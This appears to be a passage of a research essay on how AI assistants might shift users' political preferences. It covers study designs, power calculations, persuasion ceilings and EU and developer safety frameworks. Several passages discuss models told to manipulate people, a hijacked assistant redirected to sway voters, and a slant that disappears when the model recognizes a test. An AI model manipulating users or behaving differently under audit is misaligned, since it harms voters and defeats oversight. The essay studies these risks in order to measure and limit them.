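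Web searches barely changed at first. But from the 20th week after adoption, people made about 7 fewer searches a week, down 22% from 33 before adoption. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% range from almost no change to a fall of 43%. Visits to less popular websites also fell, but Padilla and colleagues found no effect on visits to Reddit, Wikipedia, social media or news sites.

The 20-week delay is a potential problem for studies of bans and outages, which may not last long enough to reverse a habit that took that long to form. The stable news visits suggest that early adopters didn't replace their political sources with an assistant. But that was in 2023, when most assistants couldn't look up current events as they can now.

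People choose when to adopt an AI assistant, but not when a mast is built or a ban takes effect. A new job may lead someone to start using ChatGPT and change their browsing habits in the same month. Comparing them with later adopters doesn't separate the effect of ChatGPT from the effect of the job. This problem would be worse for political attitudes, because a new job, a degree or a move to a city can change those too.

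Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 services, so participants couldn't switch to a rival on the same computer. The longer break reduced loneliness by 0.10 standard deviations relative to the shorter one, and the difference was 0.16 two weeks after the break ended. Some participants said they had asked friends or colleagues things they would otherwise have asked an AI. That could plausibly expose them to different political views, but the published outcomes concern well-being, social life and work.

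### The closest studies of politics

NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) described people using ChatGPT to research their ballots before the American midterms in November. McQue's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reported that chatbots were recommending candidates and getting facts about voting wrong. A month after the election, no study seems to have estimated whether using chatbots this way changed any votes.

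The closest natural experiment on political expression is the release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues, 2026) analyses millions of comments in Reddit's largest political forum from before and after that date. Liberal users' comments became more liberal and conservative users' more conservative. The shift was large enough to move the median user into the most extreme 30% of their side. Comments also became less toxic and less hostile.

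These changes don't show that users' opinions moved. The shift toward the extremes was concentrated among less active users, whose comments also showed the most signs of machine writing. Wang and colleagues find that such comments tend to echo the post they reply to, so a user might paste in a reply more liberal than their own views without necessarily changing their mind. The measure of ideology also scores phrases by how often each party uses them in Congress. An assistant that writes more like a politician could therefore push both sides' scores outward without making anyone's position more extreme. ChatGPT was released three weeks after the 2022 midterms, which could also have caused the shift, although Wang and colleagues ran several tests that count against this. Everyone on Reddit gained access at once, which left no part of the forum as a control.

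Other researchers have used the same date to study fear of losing work. *From Aspiration to Disillusion?* (Inglese, 2025) followed British graduates from fields that AI threatened to different degrees. In most versions of the analysis, greater exposure raised support for redistribution by about 0.02 points on a 5-point scale. Effects on voting were weak. *AI and cosmopolitanism* (Balcázar, Becher and Stegmuller, 2024) also uses the announcement of ChatGPT to study attitudes to redistribution and collective action. Neither study measures the influence of an assistant's answers, because people can worry about AI without ever using an assistant.

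*Rage Against the Machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024), a randomized experiment with 1,041 British adults, found that direct exposure to generative AI increased support for progressive social policy without making people feel their jobs were at greater risk. Exposure can therefore affect political answers, at least in the short run. A proposed study, *Does AI Use Make People More Conservative or More Progressive?*, would test longer-run effects by comparing six months of unrestricted chatbot use with six months of using a chatbot instructed to give balanced views.

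### Why the political question is harder

Users and non-users of AI assistants differ politically before any assistant has influenced them. *The Politics of AI* (Bloom and Makridis, 2026) reports that 30.1% of Democrats and 25% of Republicans in an early 2026 survey of American workers used AI often in their jobs. In a sample of 1,000 workers from each party, these rates would make Democrats 54.6% of frequent users (301 of 551) and 48.2% of everyone else (699 of 1,449). Comparing the two groups would therefore show a gap of more than 6 points even if AI had not changed anyone's vote.

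Bloom and Makridis show that the partisan gap in use is no longer significant once they control for education, and reverses when they add controls for occupation and industry. A comparison of users and non-users could therefore be biased in either direction, depending on which controls the researcher chooses.

When researchers compare places instead of people, AI's effects on the local economy can distort the results. In *The Electoral Consequences of AI Adoption*, Antoniades, Balcazar and colleagues (2025) measured how much AI jobs added to the demand for workers in each American county. A one-standard-deviation increase raised the Democratic share of the presidential vote by 3.4 percentage points between 2020 and 2024. They attribute this partly to moderates rewarding the governing party for a stronger economy and partly to educated workers moving in. Educated counties may also have been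 drifting toward the Democrats for other reasons, though the researchers used the previous pair of elections to check for this. Either way, anyone who used the local spread of AI as an instrument for assistant use would mistake the effects of jobs and migration for the effects of conversations with assistants.

Political events also change how people use assistants. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* found that Americans' political messages to chatbots became more opinionated, emotional and extreme after the Associated Press declared on 6 November 2024 that Donald Trump had won the presidency. Messages from other countries showed no comparable change. If a developer had updated its model that week, a researcher could have mistaken the election's effect for the update's. Chat logs also can't replace a survey, because few political messages express an opinion.

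### How many people a study needs

Even a perfect comparison needs a large sample to find a small effect. Suppose half of all voters support a party and researchers want to detect a shift of 1 percentage point. They compare two groups of equal size, use the standard 5% significance test and want an 80% chance of finding the effect if it exists. The number of people needed in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.01² ≈ 39,200

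The 1.96 comes from the significance test and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detecting the effect. The required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the effect, so halving the effect quadruples the required sample.

Suppose the event changes the assistant's influence on only a fifth of the people in the study. A 1-point shift among them moves the group average by 0.2 points, so the study needs 25 times as many people, or about 980,000 per group. About half of American adults use chatbots, and 42% of those users search for information with them, according to the Pew Research Center figures in McQue's report. That is 21% of adults, and fewer will have asked about an election, so a fifth is not a pessimistic assumption.

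Switching has a similar effect. If 40% of the people who lose an assistant replace it with one that influences them in the same way, a 1-point effect shrinks to 0.6 points and the required sample rises from 39,200 to about 109,000. By comparison, Zhao and colleagues chose their sample to detect effects of 0.3 standard deviations, which would be a 15-point shift in support for this party.

Researchers can reduce these sample sizes by surveying the same people before and after the event. If the two answers correlate at 0.9, which is plausible for party support over a few months, the earlier answer accounts for 81% of the variation in the later one. The study then needs 19% of the original sample, or about 7,500 people per group if everyone is affected and 186,000 if a fifth are. Researchers can also limit the study to people who were already asking an assistant about politics before the event.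 This avoids most of the dilution, but the result applies only to those people.

### Studies built around product changes

Developers change their assistants far more often than governments ban them. These changes can create better comparisons than bans do, especially if a lottery decides which users get them first. The table describes four possible designs.

| Event | Data | Comparison | Main survey outcome |
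|---|---|---|---|
| Staggered release of memory or voice | The date each account got the feature, its use, and surveys before release and 1 and 6 months after | Accounts with the feature and accounts still waiting, in the same country and on the same plan | Policy choices when everyone assumes the same facts |
| Change of default model | Both models' answers to a fixed set of political questions, and surveys before and after the switch | Users moved to the new model and users whose model stayed the same | Views on issues where the two models' answers differ, and on issues where they agree |
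| Retirement of a model | Use of each model before the announcement, and surveys before it and after the retirement | Regular users of the retired model and similar users of a model that remains | Whether people would take a personal or political question to an AI or a human |
| Randomized holdout | Random assignment, records of use, and surveys over a year | Accounts with the current assistant and accounts without a chosen feature or update | Policy choices under the same facts, and vote choice |

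Memory lets an assistant use earlier conversations, which could make its replies more personal and perhaps more persuasive. Suppose a developer releases memory to a randomly chosen tenth of accounts each month for ten months. The last group can serve as a control for nine months, long enough to detect a change that takes 20 weeks to appear. Releasing memory country by country would be worse, because a few national elections could distort the comparison. Releasing it first to paying subscribers would be worse still, because they differ from other users in income and enthusiasm.

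A new default model usually reaches people who did not choose it, which removes much of the self-selection. Before the switch, researchers should ask both models the same political questions many times. Suppose the new model's answers are more favourable to rent control but no different on immigration. If users' views then shift on rent control but not on immigration, a general political trend is unlikely to be the cause. Users who had picked a particular model are an imperfect control group because they tend to be more expert. It would be better to move accounts to the new default in random order over several weeks.

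When a developer retires a model, its users usually move to a successor, so the comparison measures the difference between two models, not the effect of having an assistant. People may also be attached to the old model and angry at losing it. The baseline survey has to come before the announcement, because some users will leave as soon as they hear. If the old model was warmer than its successor, this design could test whether that warmth had made people prefer to confide in an AI.

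A holdout, in which the developer randomly chooses some accounts that won't receive a feature or update for a year, is the strongest of the four. OpenAI has already taken part in research of this kind. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) combined automated analysis of more than 3 million conversations and a survey of over 4,000 users with the 28-day trial of 981 people that later produced the results on confiding in an AI. That trial was far too small to detect a 1-point political effect, but a company with a billion users could run a large enough one. If 2% of invited users answered every survey, a group of 7,500 would require 375,000 invitations, and a group of 186,000 would require about 9.3 million.

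Unequal dropout could still produce a false result in such a study. In the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, 86% of the people assigned to two weeks without AI completed the final survey, compared with 74% of the control group. Consider a political study with the same completion rates and 100 people per group, where half of each group supports a measure and the assistant has no effect. In one group, 43 of the 86 people who answer support it. The other group loses 12 more people, and if 8 of them are supporters, 35 of the remaining 74 support it, or 47%. Researchers would find an effect of almost 3 points, about three times the one they were looking for. Offering both groups the same payment and asking about politics among many other subjects would reduce this risk.

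For all four designs, researchers should publish the questions, survey dates, main outcome and analysis before the event. Ash and colleagues similarly preregistered a three-wave survey around election day for their ballot chatbot. To separate preferences from beliefs, the questionnaire should state the facts and ask respondents to choose, for example whether to approve a visa programme that will lower local wages by 1% and fill 10,000 hospital jobs. Repeating the question after a reminder of the arguments on both sides would test for salience.

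The developer shouldn't control the results, since it has an interest in finding no effect. Meta accepted this condition for the 2020 Facebook and Instagram experiment. Users would also have to agree to let researchers link their survey answers to their accounts, and those who agree may trust the company more than other users do.

If a developer withholds a new version from individual users, the estimated effect also leaves out what they pick up from friends who have it. The developer could assign whole cities instead, so that the estimate would include most of this influence. But people in the same city share local news and elections, so a study of 200 cities would have much less statistical power than one that assigned the same millions of users individually.

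## Setting an upper limit on an assistant's effect

A study that withholds a new version of an assistant from half of its 78,400 participants would probably detect a 1-point shift in party support. A regulator may instead want an upper limit on the assistant's effect. Such a limit could apply to any of three quantities.

The average shift is the change in a party's support across the whole population. The share of people moved is the fraction whose choice changed, including those whose changes cancel out. The potential effect is the effect the assistant could have if its developer, or someone who had taken control of it, redirected it toward changing minds. An assistant could cause a tiny average shift while moving many people, and it could be capable of moving far more.

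### Why "no significant effect" is not a limit

Suppose a study finds that a new memory feature raised support for the governing party by 0.5 points, with a 95% range from −4 to 5. The result isn't significant, but the data are compatible with a rise of 5 points, so 5 is the upper limit. A larger study with the same estimate and a range from −0.2 to 1.2 would also find nothing significant, but its upper limit would be 1.2. Small studies easily produce null results, but their ranges are too wide to set a low upper limit. A study with 39,200 people per group that found no difference between the groups would have a range of about ±0.7 points.

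An assistant's effect on preferences can also be larger than the upper limit on its effect on votes. If the facts it provides raise a party's support by 3 points and its effect on preferences lowers that support by 3, the total effect is zero. To set an upper limit on the effect on preferences, researchers have to apply the same calculation to questions that hold the facts constant.

### A ceiling for an American election

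Nobody has yet measured an assistant's effect on votes in ordinary use, so a ceiling has to come from its parts:

Largest shift = reach × exposure × unconvinced share × persuasion rate × persistence × spillover

Reach is the share of voters who ask an assistant about politics. Exposure is the share of those voters who get answers favouring a particular side. The persuasion rate applies only to people who don't already support that side. Persistence is the share of the effect that lasts until people vote, and spillover is the total number of people persuaded for each user persuaded directly.

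Estimates of reach depend heavily on the question. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports that 8% of American adults were using chatbots to get election information in mid-October. In February, 13% told Pew Research Center (2026) that they used chatbots to get news. In a May poll of registered voters, 15% said they were likely to use a chatbot to learn about candidates, but only 9% of undecided voters said so (*Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?*, 2026). The highest estimate, 44%, comes from Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), in which the other 56% said they never used chatbots to inform themselves about politics. Many of the 44% may only have checked a claim they saw online.

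Exposure is harder to estimate. *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026) reports that 40% of people who used chatbots for this purpose wanted suggestions about how to choose whom to vote for. *Mapping America’s Political Conversations with Claude* (2026) found that politics made up about 0.5% of American conversations with Anthropic's assistant in April and May, and that only 3% of those ended in advice or a recommendation. Both findings can be right because the survey counts people and the usage data count conversations. If 100 people each have 13 political conversations and 40 of those people ask for advice once, 40% of the people but only 3% of the conversations involve advice. An explanation can also favour one side without recommending anything.

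In the table, the cautious inputs stay close to the measurements, while the pessimistic ones are about as bad as the evidence allows.

| Input | Cautious | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | 9.5% | 48% |
| Exposure | 46% | 100% |
| Unconvinced share | 50% | 50% |
| Persuasion rate | 10% | 29% |
| Persistence | 40% | 100% |
| Spillover | 1 | 2 |
| Largest shift in support | 0.09 points | 14 points |

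The cautious estimate of reach is Pew's 8% plus its margin of error, and the cautious estimate of exposure is the 40% who wanted voting suggestions plus the margin of error for that smaller group. This assumes that everyone who wanted suggestions got answers favouring the same side. McQue reports that chatbots recommend candidates, but does not report that they all favour the same party. The persuasion rate of 10% is roughly the share of Canadians and Poles who switched their stated vote after talking to a chatbot told to persuade them. About 40% of the effect of such conversations on British opinions remained after a month.

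The pessimistic reach is Verasight's 44% plus its margin of error. The persuasion rate of 29% is the 18.7 points that the most persuasive model achieved in Chen and colleagues' experiment, plus twice the largest standard error in that comparison. The spillover of 2 is a guess, which assumes that each user who changes their mind also changes someone else's.

Full persistence is more plausible than it sounds, because people ask more political questions when a vote is near, and the effect of an answer read the night before an election has almost no time to fade. *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* compared eight states that held primaries in May with 22 that held them later. The primaries raised politics' share of conversations by about 0.1 percentage points, or 20%. With only eight states, the increase could be due to chance, but just two of the 210 topics in the data grew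 more in the states with May primaries.

The pessimistic ceiling is about 160 times the cautious one because five inputs differ, reach by a factor of 5 and the other four by a factor of 2 to 3 each. If each input had an independent 1 in 10 chance of being as bad as its pessimistic value, the chance of all five being that bad would be 1 in 100,000. They probably aren't independent, since people would ask a trusted assistant more political questions and also repeat more of its answers. It would be better to give each input a probability distribution, include these links, and report the shift that only 5% of simulations exceed.

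Even 48% may be an underestimate of reach. In the May poll, 62% of registered voters said they would use Google Search to learn about candidates, and Google places AI summaries above many of its results. People who read those summaries may not think they are using a chatbot.

Exposure is probably the easiest input to estimate more accurately, because auditors can put the same political questions to an assistant thousands of times. Suppose 60% of its answers favour one party and 40% favour the other, and both kinds are equally persuasive. The net exposure is then 20%, and the pessimistic ceiling falls from 14 points to 2.8, although the assistant would still be persuading just as many people.

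### How many people changed their minds

Suppose that support for a measure would be 50% without the assistant and is 52% with it. Perhaps 2 in every 100 people moved toward support and nobody moved away. Or perhaps all 50 opponents became supporters and 48 of the 50 supporters became opponents, which also leaves 52 supporters. The data are the same in both cases. In general, if y0 is support without the assistant and y1 is support with it:

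Share moved toward support is at least y1 − y0 (or zero, if that is negative) and at most the smaller of y1 and 1 − y0

In this case, the range is 2% to 50%. Researchers can fix the figure at 2% only by assuming that the assistant moves nobody away from support. Random assignment and larger samples don't narrow the range, because it would be just as wide if researchers knew both percentages exactly.

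The assumption may be reasonable for a campaign's chatbot that argues for one side, although some people react against such arguments, as many did against the chatbots that discussed the defence budget. It is much less reasonable for an assistant that agrees with whatever each user already thinks.

Asking people for their views before the experiment can narrow the range considerably. Suppose half of the participants start as supporters and half as opponents, with these results:

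| Starting view | Support without the assistant | Support with it | Moved toward support | Moved away from support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters | 96% | 90% | 0% to 4% | 6% to 10% |
| Opponents | 4% | 14% | 10% to 14% | 0% to 4% |
| Everyone | 50% | 52% | 5% to 9% | 3% to 7% |

The average shift is still 2 points, but it's now clear that the assistant moved at least 8% of people and at most 16%. Some moved in each direction, so the assumption that nobody moved away was false. Researchers could narrow the range further by dividing people by how firmly they held their first view, though the smaller groups would give noisier estimates.

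The share of people whose views shift matters more than the average shift when judging manipulation. If an assistant exploits one user's loneliness to push her to the left and another's to push him to the right, it has wronged both, even though the election result stays the same.

### What a redirected assistant could do

A natural experiment measures the effect of a medium as it was at the time. In Martin and Yurukoglu's model, the effect of Fox News on the Republican vote grew almost fourteenfold between 2000 and 2008. An upper limit set at twice the 2000 estimate would have been too low by a factor of almost seven by 2008.

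If an assistant has never promoted a candidate, data from its bans, outages and releases contain no information about how users would respond if it started to, no matter how large the study is.

Researchers can instead instruct a model to manipulate people and measure how well it does. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) describes nine such studies by Google DeepMind, with more than 10,000 participants in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. The models used manipulative tactics most when the researchers explicitly told them to. They were least effective at manipulating people about health. Success in one domain didn't predict success in another, so a weak result for dietary supplements can't set an upper limit for investments or elections.

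Tests of this kind establish only a lower limit on what a model can do, because they cover only the instructions researchers thought of and usually a single conversation. Someone who redirected a real assistant could also retrain it, use its memory of each user and continue for months.

The number of people the assistant could reach before anyone noticed a slant sets a firmer limit, which holds however persuasive the model is. Suppose 2% of voters ask it about the election each week, half of them already support the favoured side, and outside auditors would detect a new slant within a week. Even if the assistant persuaded all the others, support would rise by only 1 point in that time, plus any effect those users had on other people. But more voters would ask just before an election, and the auditors might miss a slant that appeared only in replies to undecided users, or one that disappeared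 whenever the model recognized a test.

### Predicting and penalizing preference shifts

Developers could also try to predict changes in preferences before they release a system. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to do this for recommender systems, the algorithms that choose what appears in a feed. Training such a system to maximize long-term engagement rewards it for giving users a strong taste for something it can supply in bulk.

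The method starts with records of what the system showed each user and what they picked. It assumes a known rule connecting preferences to choices, under which people usually but not always pick what they value most. A neural network then learns to infer a user's current preferences from her history and to predict how they will change. The developer tests a new algorithm by simulating it. The network predicts the user's next choice, adds that choice to her history, predicts the one after that, and so on.

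The developer then compares the predicted preferences with preferences that would result from shifts judged safe. Carroll and colleagues use two such baselines. One is the user's initial preferences. The other is the preferences she would develop if the feed were random, which they call natural preference shifts. The excess is measured through the items she picks:

Excess = value of her picks under her new preferences − value of the same picks under the safe preferences

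Suppose a feed shows Ana clips of upheaval every evening until she values them at 8. She would have valued the same clips at 3 after a random feed, and at 2 at the start. The penalized system adds these three values, so the feed scores 13. A more varied feed that leaves her tastes alone might be worth 6 to her under each set of preferences, for a score of 18. The penalized system would therefore choose the varied feed, while a system trained only for engagement would choose the clips of upheaval.

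Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users, because nobody can observe real users' true preferences. The table shows results for systems trained with long-term rewards and full knowledge of how the simulated users change.

| Value of the items users picked | Trained for engagement | Trained with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Under their current preferences (engagement) | 7.49 | 5.28 |
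| Under their initial preferences | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Under the preferences a random feed would produce | −1.09 | 4.57 |

Without the penalty, the system led users to pick things they would not previously have valued at all. The penalty prevented this but reduced engagement by 30%, a loss many companies would be reluctant to accept.

In practice, developers would have to rely on the neural network's predictions, which were less accurate. For an unpenalized system that Carroll and colleagues trained on simulated interactions, the network estimated a total of 7.17 across the three values, while the true total was 3.36. It still ranked that system below the penalized one, so the method worked for choosing between systems. But setting an upper limit also requires accurate estimates, and this one made the worse system look much safer than it was.

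#### Would it work for assistants?

The rule connecting preferences to choices is harder to write for an assistant than for a feed. A feed's user picks from several items, but an assistant usually gives a single reply. If Ana asks a follow-up question, she may be interested, confused or annoyed. Letting her choose between two replies would produce better data, though people may choose a reply for its style rather than its content. With simulated users, however, a moderately wrong rule did not necessarily ruin the predictions.

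A random baseline makes even less sense, because random replies to a question about taxes would be useless, whereas a random feed of videos is at least watchable. A developer could instead use a search engine, an earlier model or a random choice among several competent replies as the baseline, but what counts as safe would depend on the choice. Kanwal and Tran would not accept any of them as neutral.

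Using initial preferences as the baseline avoids that choice but treats every change as suspect. Someone who asks an assistant to teach her about opera may want her tastes to change. Carroll and colleagues accept that nobody should want a system that tries to keep users' preferences fixed. Kanwal and Tran distinguish four layers of preferences: short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values. A developer could penalize shifts in values heavily and shifts in short-term wants lightly. This would be difficult because political conversations can affect several layers at once, and data on clicks or replies mostly concern short-term wants.

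The simulation also left out the main difficulty in studying politics, which is that real users learn about the world. The simulated users' preferences changed only in response to what they expected the feed to offer. If Ana starts asking more about corruption after reading about a scandal, the network may record a new preference when only her beliefs have changed. Carroll and colleagues expect that capturing such effects would require much more data, and more varied data.

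The method's predictions are at least testable. A developer could predict how a new version will change users' answers to questions that hold the facts constant, release that version to a random half of accounts, and compare the prediction with the measured change. Several accurate predictions in a row would justify some confidence in the next one, provided the next version wasn't very different from the earlier ones.

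### What the law and developers use now

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has banned some manipulative AI systems since February 2025. The 2021 draft that Franklin and colleagues quote covered subliminal techniques that cause physical or psychological harm. The final law also covers purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies when a technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

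This ban contains no numerical threshold. Because it covers harm to a single person, a developer couldn't defend itself by showing that its average effect was close to zero, and the share of people moved is more relevant. The ban also applies to decisions rather than preferences, so an assistant that slowly gave Ana a taste for upheaval might fall outside it unless she then made a decision that caused significant harm.

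The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, asks developers of the most advanced models to assess four severe risks, including harmful manipulation. The code is voluntary, but signing it is one way for a company to show that it complies with the AI Act's rules for these models. The European Commission has been able to enforce those rules since August 2026. The code mainly concerns manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers, so estimates of the average shift and the potential effect would be useful. However, each company defines its own risk levels.

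Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines such a level. A model reaches the level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, enough that it could reasonably be expected to cause severe additional harm. The framework doesn't put a number on "substantially", and it describes the level as exploratory. Google measures the additional harm against a world without generative AI. But when Google decides whether to release a model that has reached the level, it may consider that rival models are equally capable and have weaker safeguards. If every developer reasoned this way, they could all release models that reach the level.

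Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a test of a model that the company has since replaced. Of 610 British participants, 421 talked to a chatbot told to persuade them and allowed to use manipulative tactics, while 189 read flashcards with common arguments. The researchers measured changes in opinion and willingness to donate or sign a petition. On most measures, the chatbots were significantly more effective than the flashcards. Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative tactics more often than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, but was not significantly more effective. Google concluded that the results did not come near its warning threshold.

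The lack of a significant difference between the two models is weak reassurance. Even if all 421 people had talked to each model, the margin of error for a difference in petition signing could be as large as 7 percentage points. The test also measured only outcomes. Google's researchers distinguish outcome harms from process harms, in which a model bypasses people's reasoning, but the framework covers only outcome harms, so it can miss preference manipulation that has no severe consequences.

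Other developers differ on whether to set a threshold at all. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) includes an assessment of harmful manipulation under the company's own framework. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks tracked by its Preparedness Framework and chose to address it through rules on how people may use its models. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026), a commentary on the latest version of Google's framework, objects that the framework still depends on internal judgement, with limited accountability to anyone outside the company.

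A numerical threshold would make outside checks easier. For example, a new model could pass only if the upper end of the 95% range for its increase in petition signing over the previous model was below 5 percentage points. If the two models were equally persuasive, the new one would have an 80% chance of passing a test with about 1,570 people per model. But five successive models could each add 3 points and pass, for a total increase of 15. Comparing every model with the same flashcards would prevent that.
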